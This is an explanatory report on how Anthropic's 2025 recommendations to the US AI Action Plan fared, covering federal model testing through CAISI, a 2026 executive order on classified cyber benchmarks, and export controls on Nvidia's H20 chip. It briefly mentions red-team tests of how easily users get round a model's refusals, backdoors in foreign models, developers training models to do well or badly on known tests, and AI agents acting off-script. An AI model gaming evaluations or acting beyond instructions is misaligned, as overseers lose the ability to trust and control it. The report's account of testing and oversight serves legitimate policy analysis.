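# Anthropic's 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan and how they fared

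## The request for comment, the submission and the plan

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, contains the second Trump administration's recommendations to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. It covers subjects ranging from building permits for data centers to export controls on chips. The administration asked the public for ideas before drafting the plan. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, was one of the companies that responded, sending a ten-page submission with 30 bulleted requests on 6 March 2025. Both texts are public, so anyone can check each request against the plan.

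### The call for ideas

The process started with an executive order, a presidential instruction that binds federal agencies within the President's existing powers but cannot make new law or spend money that Congress has not granted. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump used one to revoke Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan for doing so.

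Executive Order 14179 also required those officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked Biden order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. This made the timing awkward for some of Anthropic's requests, which built on Biden-era work. The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. It wanted to keep and tighten the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips those in the middle tier could import. It also recommended using a National Security Memorandum on AI from October 2024.

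The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran the consultation. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne Parker, then the office's second-in-command, said that her colleagues looked forward to incorporating the public's ideas. The National Science Foundation published the formal terms on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Respondents had until 15 March to send one reply each, of at most 15 pages, on any of about twenty listed topics or another AI policy matter. OSTP encouraged them to propose concrete actions. Five of Anthropic's six subjects correspond closely to listed topics. The sixth, measuring AI's effects on the economy, matches less closely, and the nearest topic is "education and workforce".

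Every respondent had to declare that the government could reuse the contents of the reply "without attribution". The plan therefore does not identify a source for passages that resemble a respondent's comment.

NITRD, the federal coordination office that handled the replies, lists 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and comments that did not address the request. Early tallies were lower. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives more than 8,700 as of 18 March in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. The White House (2025) released the full set in April. A later IAPP analysis, *AI in every home*, attributes some 755 comments to organisations and more than 9,000 to individuals. Nearly all the individuals raised copyright in the training of AI models, which the plan does not address, so the number of comments on a subject did not determine whether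 the plan covered it. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI and IBM among the other companies that commented.

### What Anthropic meant by "powerful AI"

The submission rests on a forecast. Anthropic (2025) told OSTP that developers would build "powerful AI" before the administration left office, and urged the government to treat the technology as a critical national asset. By powerful AI the company meant a large advance on the models of early 2025, with four properties:

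- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work: text, audio and video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, much as a capable employee would.
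- It can act on the physical world through digital connections, by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

Anthropic sums all this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". For the fuller argument, the company pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The definition describes abilities but gives no test for them. Anthropic didn't specify how many disciplines count as "most" or who judges whether a model reasons like a Nobel laureate in each, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

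Anthropic's submission states firmly that powerful AI will arrive during this administration, whose term ends in January 2029. It says more cautiously that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives an earliest date but no latest one. The summary on Anthropic's website is bolder than both statements, saying that the company expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

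Neither document shows how Anthropic arrived at the date. The submission cites current research trajectories, and the website adds the company's newest products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, as further evidence. An official who doubted the forecast would have had little to check it against. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the reply, since it already had federal agencies as customers and four of its requests were aimed at getting agencies to adopt more AI.

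Still, some of the requests depend on the forecast more than others. Faster permits for power lines make sense to anyone who expects data centers to keep growing, whether or not AI that matches Nobel laureates arrives in 2027. Studying how AI might change the national tax base, or what security is needed to keep control of highly autonomous models, is urgent mainly for someone who takes the forecast's dates seriously.

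### Thirty requests under six heads

Anthropic divided its recommendations into national security and prosperity, and a few terms recur in both. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make such a model by *training* it, which means using specialised chips to run an enormous number of calculations over large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Computing power*, or "compute", is the chip capacity needed to train a model and to run it afterwards, so a country short of advanced chips, or of electricity to power them, can build and use less AI.

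The security requests belong together because stealing a model's weights is a way around export controls on chips. The controls aim to keep computing power from rival states, but a thief with a finished model's weights has the product of that computing power without needing the chips to train it. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously harm the whole system of controls.

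| Half of the submission | Head | Overall goal | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Model testing | Federal capacity to assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic, for security uses and misuses | 4 |
| National security | Export controls | Stronger controls on computing power and on certain model weights | 4 |
| National security | Laboratory security | Much better protection of frontier laboratories, in partnership with industry | 8 |
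| Prosperity | Energy | 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 | 5 |
| Prosperity | Government adoption | AI assistance wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | 4 |
| Prosperity | Economic monitoring | Better federal data on AI adoption and its economic effects | 5 |

Some bullets ask for a specific decision, such as a new question in a named Census Bureau survey. Others ask the government only to "consider" or "explore" something, which commits it to little. The count of 30 excludes a few proposals made outside the bullets: the overall goals in the table, a joint working group of the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence on procurement rules, and a closing appeal for AI companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and secure their models.

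### What kind of document the plan is

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) 181 days after the order that called for it. The plan's signatories were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, in his second role as national security adviser. The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, the workforce, and the use of AI in industry and government. The second, on infrastructure, covers permitting, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on international diplomacy and security, covers exports, export controls, biosecurity and the evaluation of frontier models for security risks.

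The White House (2025) said in its announcement that the plan recommended "over 90" actions. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, counts 103, which matches the number of bullets under the plan's "Recommended Policy Actions" headings (58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third). One bullet, on building and updating security evaluations of AI, appears twice, so there are 102 different actions.

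Anthropic's six headings do not match the plan's pillars. For example, counterparts to the laboratory security requests are spread across the first two pillars, under headings on AI adoption, the protection of American innovations, high-security data centers and critical infrastructure. The two texts also start from different expectations. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compared AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once, but they set no date for any level of capability.

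In the plan's introduction, the three signatories describe its contents as "policy recommendations". The same day's announcement went further and said the administration would take these actions "in the coming weeks and months". The text of the plan better fits the description "recommendations". Most bullets name a lead agency or the agencies that should take part, though the four on the electricity grid name none. No bullet includes funding or a deadline. Even the most strongly worded bullets depend on further action. One calls for a mandate that agencies give employees access to frontier language models where their work could benefit, but no agency has to comply until an official with the necessary authority issues that mandate.

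The IAPP analysis describes the plan as an advisory document without the force of law or any direct authority over what the government does. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says the plan's proposals are limited to tools that the federal government and its agencies already have. The plan contains no legislative priorities. This put some of Anthropic's requests at a disadvantage, whatever the drafters thought of them, because they depended on Congress. The company had asked for more money for the office that enforces export controls, joint work with lawmakers on the budget for federal AI purchases, and talks with them about the tax base.

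On the day the plan was published, Trump also signed three executive orders, on data center permits, the export of American AI technology and what the administration calls "woke AI" in government. Unlike the plan itself, the orders bind agencies, so they made parts of it mandatory.

### Adopted, changed or ignored

Almost any request will resemble something in a plan with 103 bullets, so comparing the two texts requires a fixed rule. A request counts as *adopted* if the plan includes the same action for the same purpose, *changed* if the plan includes the action with a different scope, lead agency or purpose, and *ignored* if the plan has no counterpart to it.

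Anthropic asked the government to "explore opportunities to leverage federal real estate" for building power plants and new data centers side by side. The White House plan recommends making federal lands available for data centers and the power generation that serves them, and having agencies with large land holdings identify suitable sites. This request counts as adopted because the action and purpose are the same, though the plan's wording is firmer, since it calls for carrying out the idea rather than exploring it. The request would have counted as changed if the plan had offered the land only for military data centers, and as ignored if the plan had dealt only with permits on private land, even if those permits helped the same companies.

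This report calls a recommendation "adopted" if the plan's text matches it, whether or not Anthropic's submission caused the match. Many organisations made similar recommendations, and the administration had its own ideas before it opened the consultation.

The verdict on a request also does not show whether the government acted on it. The plan's sentence on federal land, for example, did not itself open any sites. Agencies still had to find the land, and companies had to build on it. A request can therefore match the plan perfectly and still fail for lack of money, staff or interest. Staffing was a concern in July 2025. The IAPP analysis noted that the plan relies heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just had staff and budget cuts, and Anthropic had addressed three of its requests to NIST by name. Congress or an agency may also take up a request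 that the plan omits. The plan does not mention some subjects, such as Nvidia's H20 chip for the Chinese market, so the government's position on them has to be inferred from its other decisions.

Each request therefore needs two judgments, one on the text of the July 2025 plan and one on what the government did afterwards. The administration also treated publication and execution as different stages. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan* reported that Kratsios appeared before a House subcommittee in January 2026 to explain how the administration was carrying out the plan and where it needed Congress to step in.

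## Government testing of AI models for national security risks

Model testing is the first of the submission's six headings and includes four requests. The government already had a small body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, which was created in November 2023 as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump had since revoked that order, so the institute's future was uncertain in March 2025.

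### The requests and the evidence behind them

Anthropic asked the administration to:

- preserve the institute and build on its agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic, to improve outside testing of models for national security risks;
- direct NIST to develop national security evaluations with frontier developers, in consultation with the intelligence community and the defense and homeland security departments, and to develop a protocol for testing powerful models systematically;
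- ensure that the government has the classified computing, in the cloud and on its own premises, that thorough evaluations need;
- build a federal team with both national security knowledge and technical AI expertise, to analyze vulnerabilities and assess models already in use.

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that someone with access to a model can run. A protocol is a standing procedure for deciding which models the government tests, when and how. The request for classified computing follows from the secrecy of some test material. For example, questions about nuclear weapons design, and a model's answers to them, may be too sensitive for an ordinary commercial server.

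National security evaluations mainly measure a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. To measure capability, testers give the model tasks from a dangerous field, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its results with what people can do without its help. To measure safeguards, they test how often the model refuses harmful requests and how easily a user can get round the refusals. When a model refuses, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, so measuring capability requires a version that does not refuse. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply such versions to the government.

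Anthropic gave an example of each in its submission. On capability, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. On safeguards, it reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most of its questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made malicious intent clear. Anthropic acknowledged that DeepSeek did not itself show capabilities directly relevant to national security.

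The submission gives no scores and no count of the questions, so an official could not have judged the size of either effect from it. For details on Claude, it refers readers to the model's system card, which is Anthropic's own report on its tests. Anthropic also wrote that it had validated the Claude finding through voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes, but the footnote to that sentence cites the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finding about R1, a competitor's model, comes from Anthropic's own tests.

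The Claude result supports federal testing more strongly than the R1 result does. R1's willingness to answer did limited harm while its answers were of little use, and people who download an open model can often remove its refusals anyway. A capable model stays dangerous even if its developer has trained it to refuse, because anyone who steals the weights also gets the capability. Without its own testers, the government would have to rely on the developer's account of how capable the model is.

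### What the plan recommends

The administration had answered part of the first request before the plan appeared. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's tasks changed less than his language suggested. CAISI stayed inside NIST and was to make voluntary agreements with developers, help companies write voluntary security standards and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was also to examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a system.

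The plan then named CAISI in 16 of its 102 actions and put the center in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Other agencies were to contribute their expertise on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan justifies this work on the grounds that America leads in AI, so the risks in today's American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The first request counts as adopted, because Anthropic had asked for the institution and its work with companies to continue, and both did, though the institution was renamed.

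The second request fared less well, because the plan adopted only half of it. The plan recommends that CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions build, maintain and update security evaluations, as Anthropic wanted, but it includes no testing protocol. It doesn't specify which models CAISI should test, when a developer should provide one, or what should follow from an alarming result. The plan does recommend guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI systems, but those concern the agencies' own missions and their compliance with existing law.

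The plan discusses classified computing under high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence community. It recommends that agencies adopt classified computing environments "to support scalable and secure AI workloads", and explains that the government will probably use AI with some of its most sensitive data. Evaluators might be able to use these environments too, but the plan does not propose this. This request also counts as changed, because the plan includes classified computing for a purpose other than testing.

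The fourth request was a closer call, but it counts as adopted, in looser terms than Anthropic's. The plan recommends recruiting leading AI researchers to NIST, CAISI, the departments of Energy and Defense, and the intelligence community, so that the government can keep offering "cutting-edge evaluations and analysis". It does not call for a single team or for recruits who know about national security. However, it does propose hiring people for evaluation, and some of the agencies it names already employ security specialists.

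The White House also gave CAISI a task that Anthropic had not requested, which is to study whether frontier models from China follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. The political slant of a model's answers is a poor indicator of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. This is also the only evaluation in the plan whose results the White House explicitly suggested publishing, but only "as appropriate". A separate action covers security weaknesses in foreign models, including backdoors, and is much closer to the testing of foreign systems that Anthropic wanted.

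### Voluntary or required testing

Apart from the four requests, Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers like Anthropic "should be required" to test for them. It did not ask for such a rule immediately. It argued that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh the evidence, and that the four requests would supply that capacity.

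This position is cautious, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is when to make testing compulsory. Anthropic did not define a "critical" risk or name the official who would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The position is also circular, because while testing is voluntary, a developer can decline to share a model, and the government may then never see the evidence that would justify compulsory tests.

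The plan has no counterpart to the conditional requirement. Its evaluations are done in partnership with developers, and no action obliges a company to take part. CAISI could not impose such a duty itself because it has no power to issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The firm added that CAISI's findings could still lead to regulation, particularly if they exposed risks that existing regulatory regimes could address. The plan leaves some room for this by recommending that regulators explore, over time, how evaluations could help them apply existing law to AI.

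There are good arguments for keeping tests voluntary. The methods are immature, and a legal requirement could lock in weak tests. LawAI, in a commentary that welcomed the plan's work on evaluations, described the science of measuring AI capabilities as still in its infancy. A requirement could also favor large companies, since one of Anthropic's size can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a start-up can. The plan quotes Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Cooperation can give testers better access, because a company that trusts them may share unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Finally, a requirement on American developers would not have covered DeepSeek R1, which the government could download and test without permission.

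The argument for making testing mandatory mainly concerns companies that would prefer not to take part. A voluntary system works best with cautious developers, whose models may least need outside checks. It also lets companies postpone or skip a test when it matters most, because they expect a bad result or fear losing weeks to a rival. LawAI seems to have had part of this in mind when it said that giving the government the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against these risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan calls for more personnel and expertise but gives CAISI no new authority over developers.

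The case for waiting was reasonable in March 2025 because the submission itself contained little evidence. It became harder to make in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their own models had been involved in cyberattacks. Anthropic's condition then looked much closer to being met, but the administration kept to voluntary arrangements.

### CAISI's agreements, money and staff

CAISI inherited agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, described its work with the two companies as a task the President had set through the AI Action Plan, and said CAISI had assembled scientists expert in machine learning and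 cybersecurity.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, which went beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick had assigned it a year earlier. This was closer to Anthropic's third request than anything in the plan.

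NIST wrote that the renegotiated partnerships reflected both Lutnick's directives and the plan, so the government itself linked the plan to this later action. The number of evaluations is harder to interpret because the announcement does not list them, describe how thorough they were or report any changes companies made in response.

The center's position weakened during the year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April one director lost the job within days of getting it. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The report also mentions staff departures but doesn't say how many people remain.

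CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In June the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a directive to the center. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* treated the directive as a serious loss of influence for the government's main AI testing unit. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

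These facts weigh most heavily against the view that the fourth request was met. The plan's language on recruitment was favourable, but a center with $10 million, no permanent director and departing staff falls far short of the strong federal team Anthropic described. Testing frontier models takes people whom AI companies also want to hire, usually at much higher pay.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

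The immediate cause of the administration's next step was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws in software led the company to hold back a full public release and give access to a limited group of organisations first. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering a rule requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The rule would have made testing a condition of selling to government, but not to other customers.

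The White House instead prepared a voluntary scheme, and nearly abandoned it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a draft order after inviting leading AI executives to attend. *Politico* published a leaked copy of the draft on 22 May, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same. One of two notable differences was how long the government could have a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

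The text of Executive Order 14409, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests, to measure how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold on those tests. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, makes that decision for each model.
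3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access to the model so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that had already planned a limited release could therefore complete the whole process without delaying its public launch.

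The order also includes a safeguard for industry, which states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. This only prevents agencies from using that section as the basis for such a requirement. Congress could still pass one, and agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

The result somewhat resembles the protocol that Anthropic requested and the plan left out, since it has a common set of tests, a threshold and a procedure for handing over models. It differs in who is in charge, as Anthropic wanted NIST to develop the protocol. It also differs in what the tests cover. Anthropic based its case largely on biological weapons, while the order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities.

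### Whether the work moved to the security agencies

The order put the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge of the new scheme. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, among other officials. BGR lists the addition of this requirement as the other notable change from the May draft. When deciding which models are covered, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon representatives. The order does not mention Commerce at that step.

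The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* interprets the order much as its title suggests. The timing supports that interpretation. A month before the order, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, with agreements that allowed classified work. The order then gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies.

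In September Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the autumn officials asked the center to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that is to recommend policy on AI risks.

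But the center kept some of its role. No public document cancels its agreements with the five companies, and the June order gives no other agency the job of evaluating models for biological or chemical risks. The center also still works with the agencies that gained influence. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as the first government guidance of their kind. The practices tell companies how to prepare for such incidents, which complements model testing but does not replace it.

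The June order appears to have moved control of one important part of this work to the security agencies, which now run the classified cyber tests and decide which models deserve special handling. CAISI formally keeps the broader relationship with developers, but it has little money and no recent public results. Anthropic had wanted NIST to develop the tests with advice from the security agencies, but the June order reversed those roles for cyber risks.

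### The framework in December 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among these participants. Officials announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

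The government has sound reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computers. Those reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. The government could, without helping an attacker, publish the stages of the process, a company's rights when it disagrees with a decision, and the number of models tested.

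The Next Web makes a stronger accusation, that the secret benchmarks, unknown threshold and 30-day preview amount in practice to a mandatory test. The order sets no penalty for refusing, so this would depend on informal pressure, such as a company's fear of losing federal contracts. The secrecy makes the claim hard to confirm or rule out.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later reporting, through early December, mentions neither the framework's publication nor any model that the NSA has designated as covered. The framework remains voluntary, and there is no public evidence of how often the government has used it or whether any test has changed a model's release.

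By then the administration had shifted much of its attention to a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed in late September. Under the accord, the companies monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. On 3 December the signatories met officials and set 31 December as the date for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A month earlier, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if the largest companies set up or hired their own evaluators.

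Anthropic's conditional requirement had still not become policy. But Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that the accord's text acknowledges its measures could one day become law. Clayton's group has 120 days to produce its recommendations, so they should come in early 2027.

| Request | Counterpart in the plan | Verdict on the plan | Government action by early December 2026 |
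|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its company agreements | CAISI, the renamed institute, leads frontier evaluations in partnership with developers | Adopted | Largely carried out: agreements with five companies and more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but no permanent director and a halt to published reports |
| Have NIST develop security evaluations and a protocol for systematic testing | Evaluations, with no protocol | Changed | Partly carried out: a secret, voluntary framework for cyber capabilities, with the NSA deciding which models it covers |
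| Provide classified computing for evaluations | Classified computing for sensitive government workloads | Changed | Partly carried out: CAISI's agreements support classified testing, but the capacity available for it is not public |
| Build a team with technical and security expertise | Recruitment of AI researchers at CAISI and other agencies | Adopted | Weakly carried out: some specialist hiring, then departures, on a budget of $10 million a year |

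## The request to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China

Anthropic's first request under the submission's second heading, export controls, concerned the H20 chip. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, introduced the H20 in 2024 for China, where US rules barred sales of its better chips. Anthropic asked the administration to consider controlling the H20 too and "close this loophole".

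The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in December decided to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. Few chips of either model seem to have reached mainland China under the new policy, largely because the Chinese government restricted imports.

### Why a slow chip can generate text quickly

The case against the H20 depends on two measures of a chip, its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations the chip can do each second. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and the units that do the calculating.

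Arithmetic speed is the main limit on training, because the chip processes thousands of words at once and can use each weight it fetches from memory in thousands of calculations before it needs another. When a model generates text, the main limit is bandwidth. The model has to finish each *token*, meaning a word or part of a word, before it can start the next. For each token the chip has to fetch the weights again, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Engineers call this use of a trained model *inference*, and Anthropic called it "sampling" in its submission.

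Take a model with 70 gigabytes (GB) of weights, or 70 billion weights at one byte each, that serves one user. The chip reads 70 GB for every token, so its bandwidth divided by 70 GB gives the most tokens it can produce per second. Anthropic compared the H20 with the H100, a chip that the US did not let Nvidia sell to China. NVIDIA lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes (3,350 GB) per second. The H20's is 4.0 terabytes, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The caps are:

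- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

By this calculation, the H20 is 19% faster, which is close to published estimates such as the 20% higher peak speed in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*.

The H100, however, is much faster at arithmetic. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion calculations per second for it at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. That figure assumes *sparsity*, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros among a model's weights. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, or about 990 trillion, according to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet. The H20 performs 148 trillion, so the H100 is about 6.7 times faster, the same ratio as in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). If arithmetic were the only limit, a training job that took one month on H100s would take more than six on the same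 number of H20s.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes |
| Token cap for one user, 70 GB model | 48 per second | 57 per second | 69 per second |
| Calculations per second, 16-bit, without sparsity | about 990 trillion | 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |

The H20's lead in text generation shrinks as the number of users grows. A chip that serves many people at once can fetch each weight once and use it for a token in every reply, so arithmetic speed matters more. Each token needs roughly two calculations per weight, or 140 billion for this model. At 8-bit precision the H20 does 296 trillion calculations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens per second across all users. On these figures the H100 overtakes it at around 44 simultaneous users. The estimate leaves out the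 record of each conversation, which grows with the length of the text and must also be read from memory. Long texts therefore favor the H20, which has higher bandwidth and more memory.

Developers use generated text to build better models through *reinforcement learning*. A developer gives the model problems in a field such as mathematics or programming, has it write many attempted solutions, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts can take a large share of the computing time. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that models also write training data for other models, and that newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer.

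Anthropic was right that a chip could be poor at initial training and still help a developer advance. Its claim that the H20 "excels" at generating text was less precise. The submission contains no figures, and a developer who generates thousands of attempts at once may be limited by the H20's low computing power.

The loophole existed because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, limited chips' processing performance and their performance relative to size, but not their memory bandwidth. Nvidia could reduce the H20's processing performance to fit the limits and keep its fast memory. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the limits, or restricting any data center chip packaged with the type of high-bandwidth memory that BIS already controlled when sold separately.

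### The licence requirement of April 2025

According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s by the spring, worth over $16 billion and enough to more than double China's stock of the chip. IFP argued that BIS could stop the shipments without a new rule, because existing rules forbade exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay below that size, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 each. IFP thought this unlikely because developers get much better results from large clusters.

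Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had cited the same supercomputer restrictions against the H20. From April 2025, about a month after Anthropic asked for H20 sales to China to be stopped, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the chip there, and sales stopped.

The stop lasted until July, when the administration said it would let sales resume, shortly before the White House published the plan. Officials had changed how they meant to treat licence applications. The H20 still needed a licence in December, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

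### The plan's silence and Anthropic's objection

The export controls section of the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens by describing the denial of advanced computing to foreign adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", a principle that would support Anthropic's request. The actions that follow concern enforcement, such as using location features on chips to check that they are not in countries of concern. The plan also proposes new controls on components of chipmaking machines and pressure on allies to adopt American restrictions.

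None of these actions changes which finished chips China may buy, and the plan never names the H20. The word "loopholes" in one heading refers to chipmaking equipment. The request counts as ignored because the plan states a principle that could justify a control but does not impose the control.

On the day the White House released the plan, Anthropic welcomed much of it but said it was concerned about the H20 reversal. It quoted and agreed with the sentence on denying adversaries computing power, and argued that controls on the H20 were consistent with the plan's recommendations. It wrote that exporting the chip would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance".

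Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, already made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it argued that Huawei could not make enough of them, citing testimony by Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. It added that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

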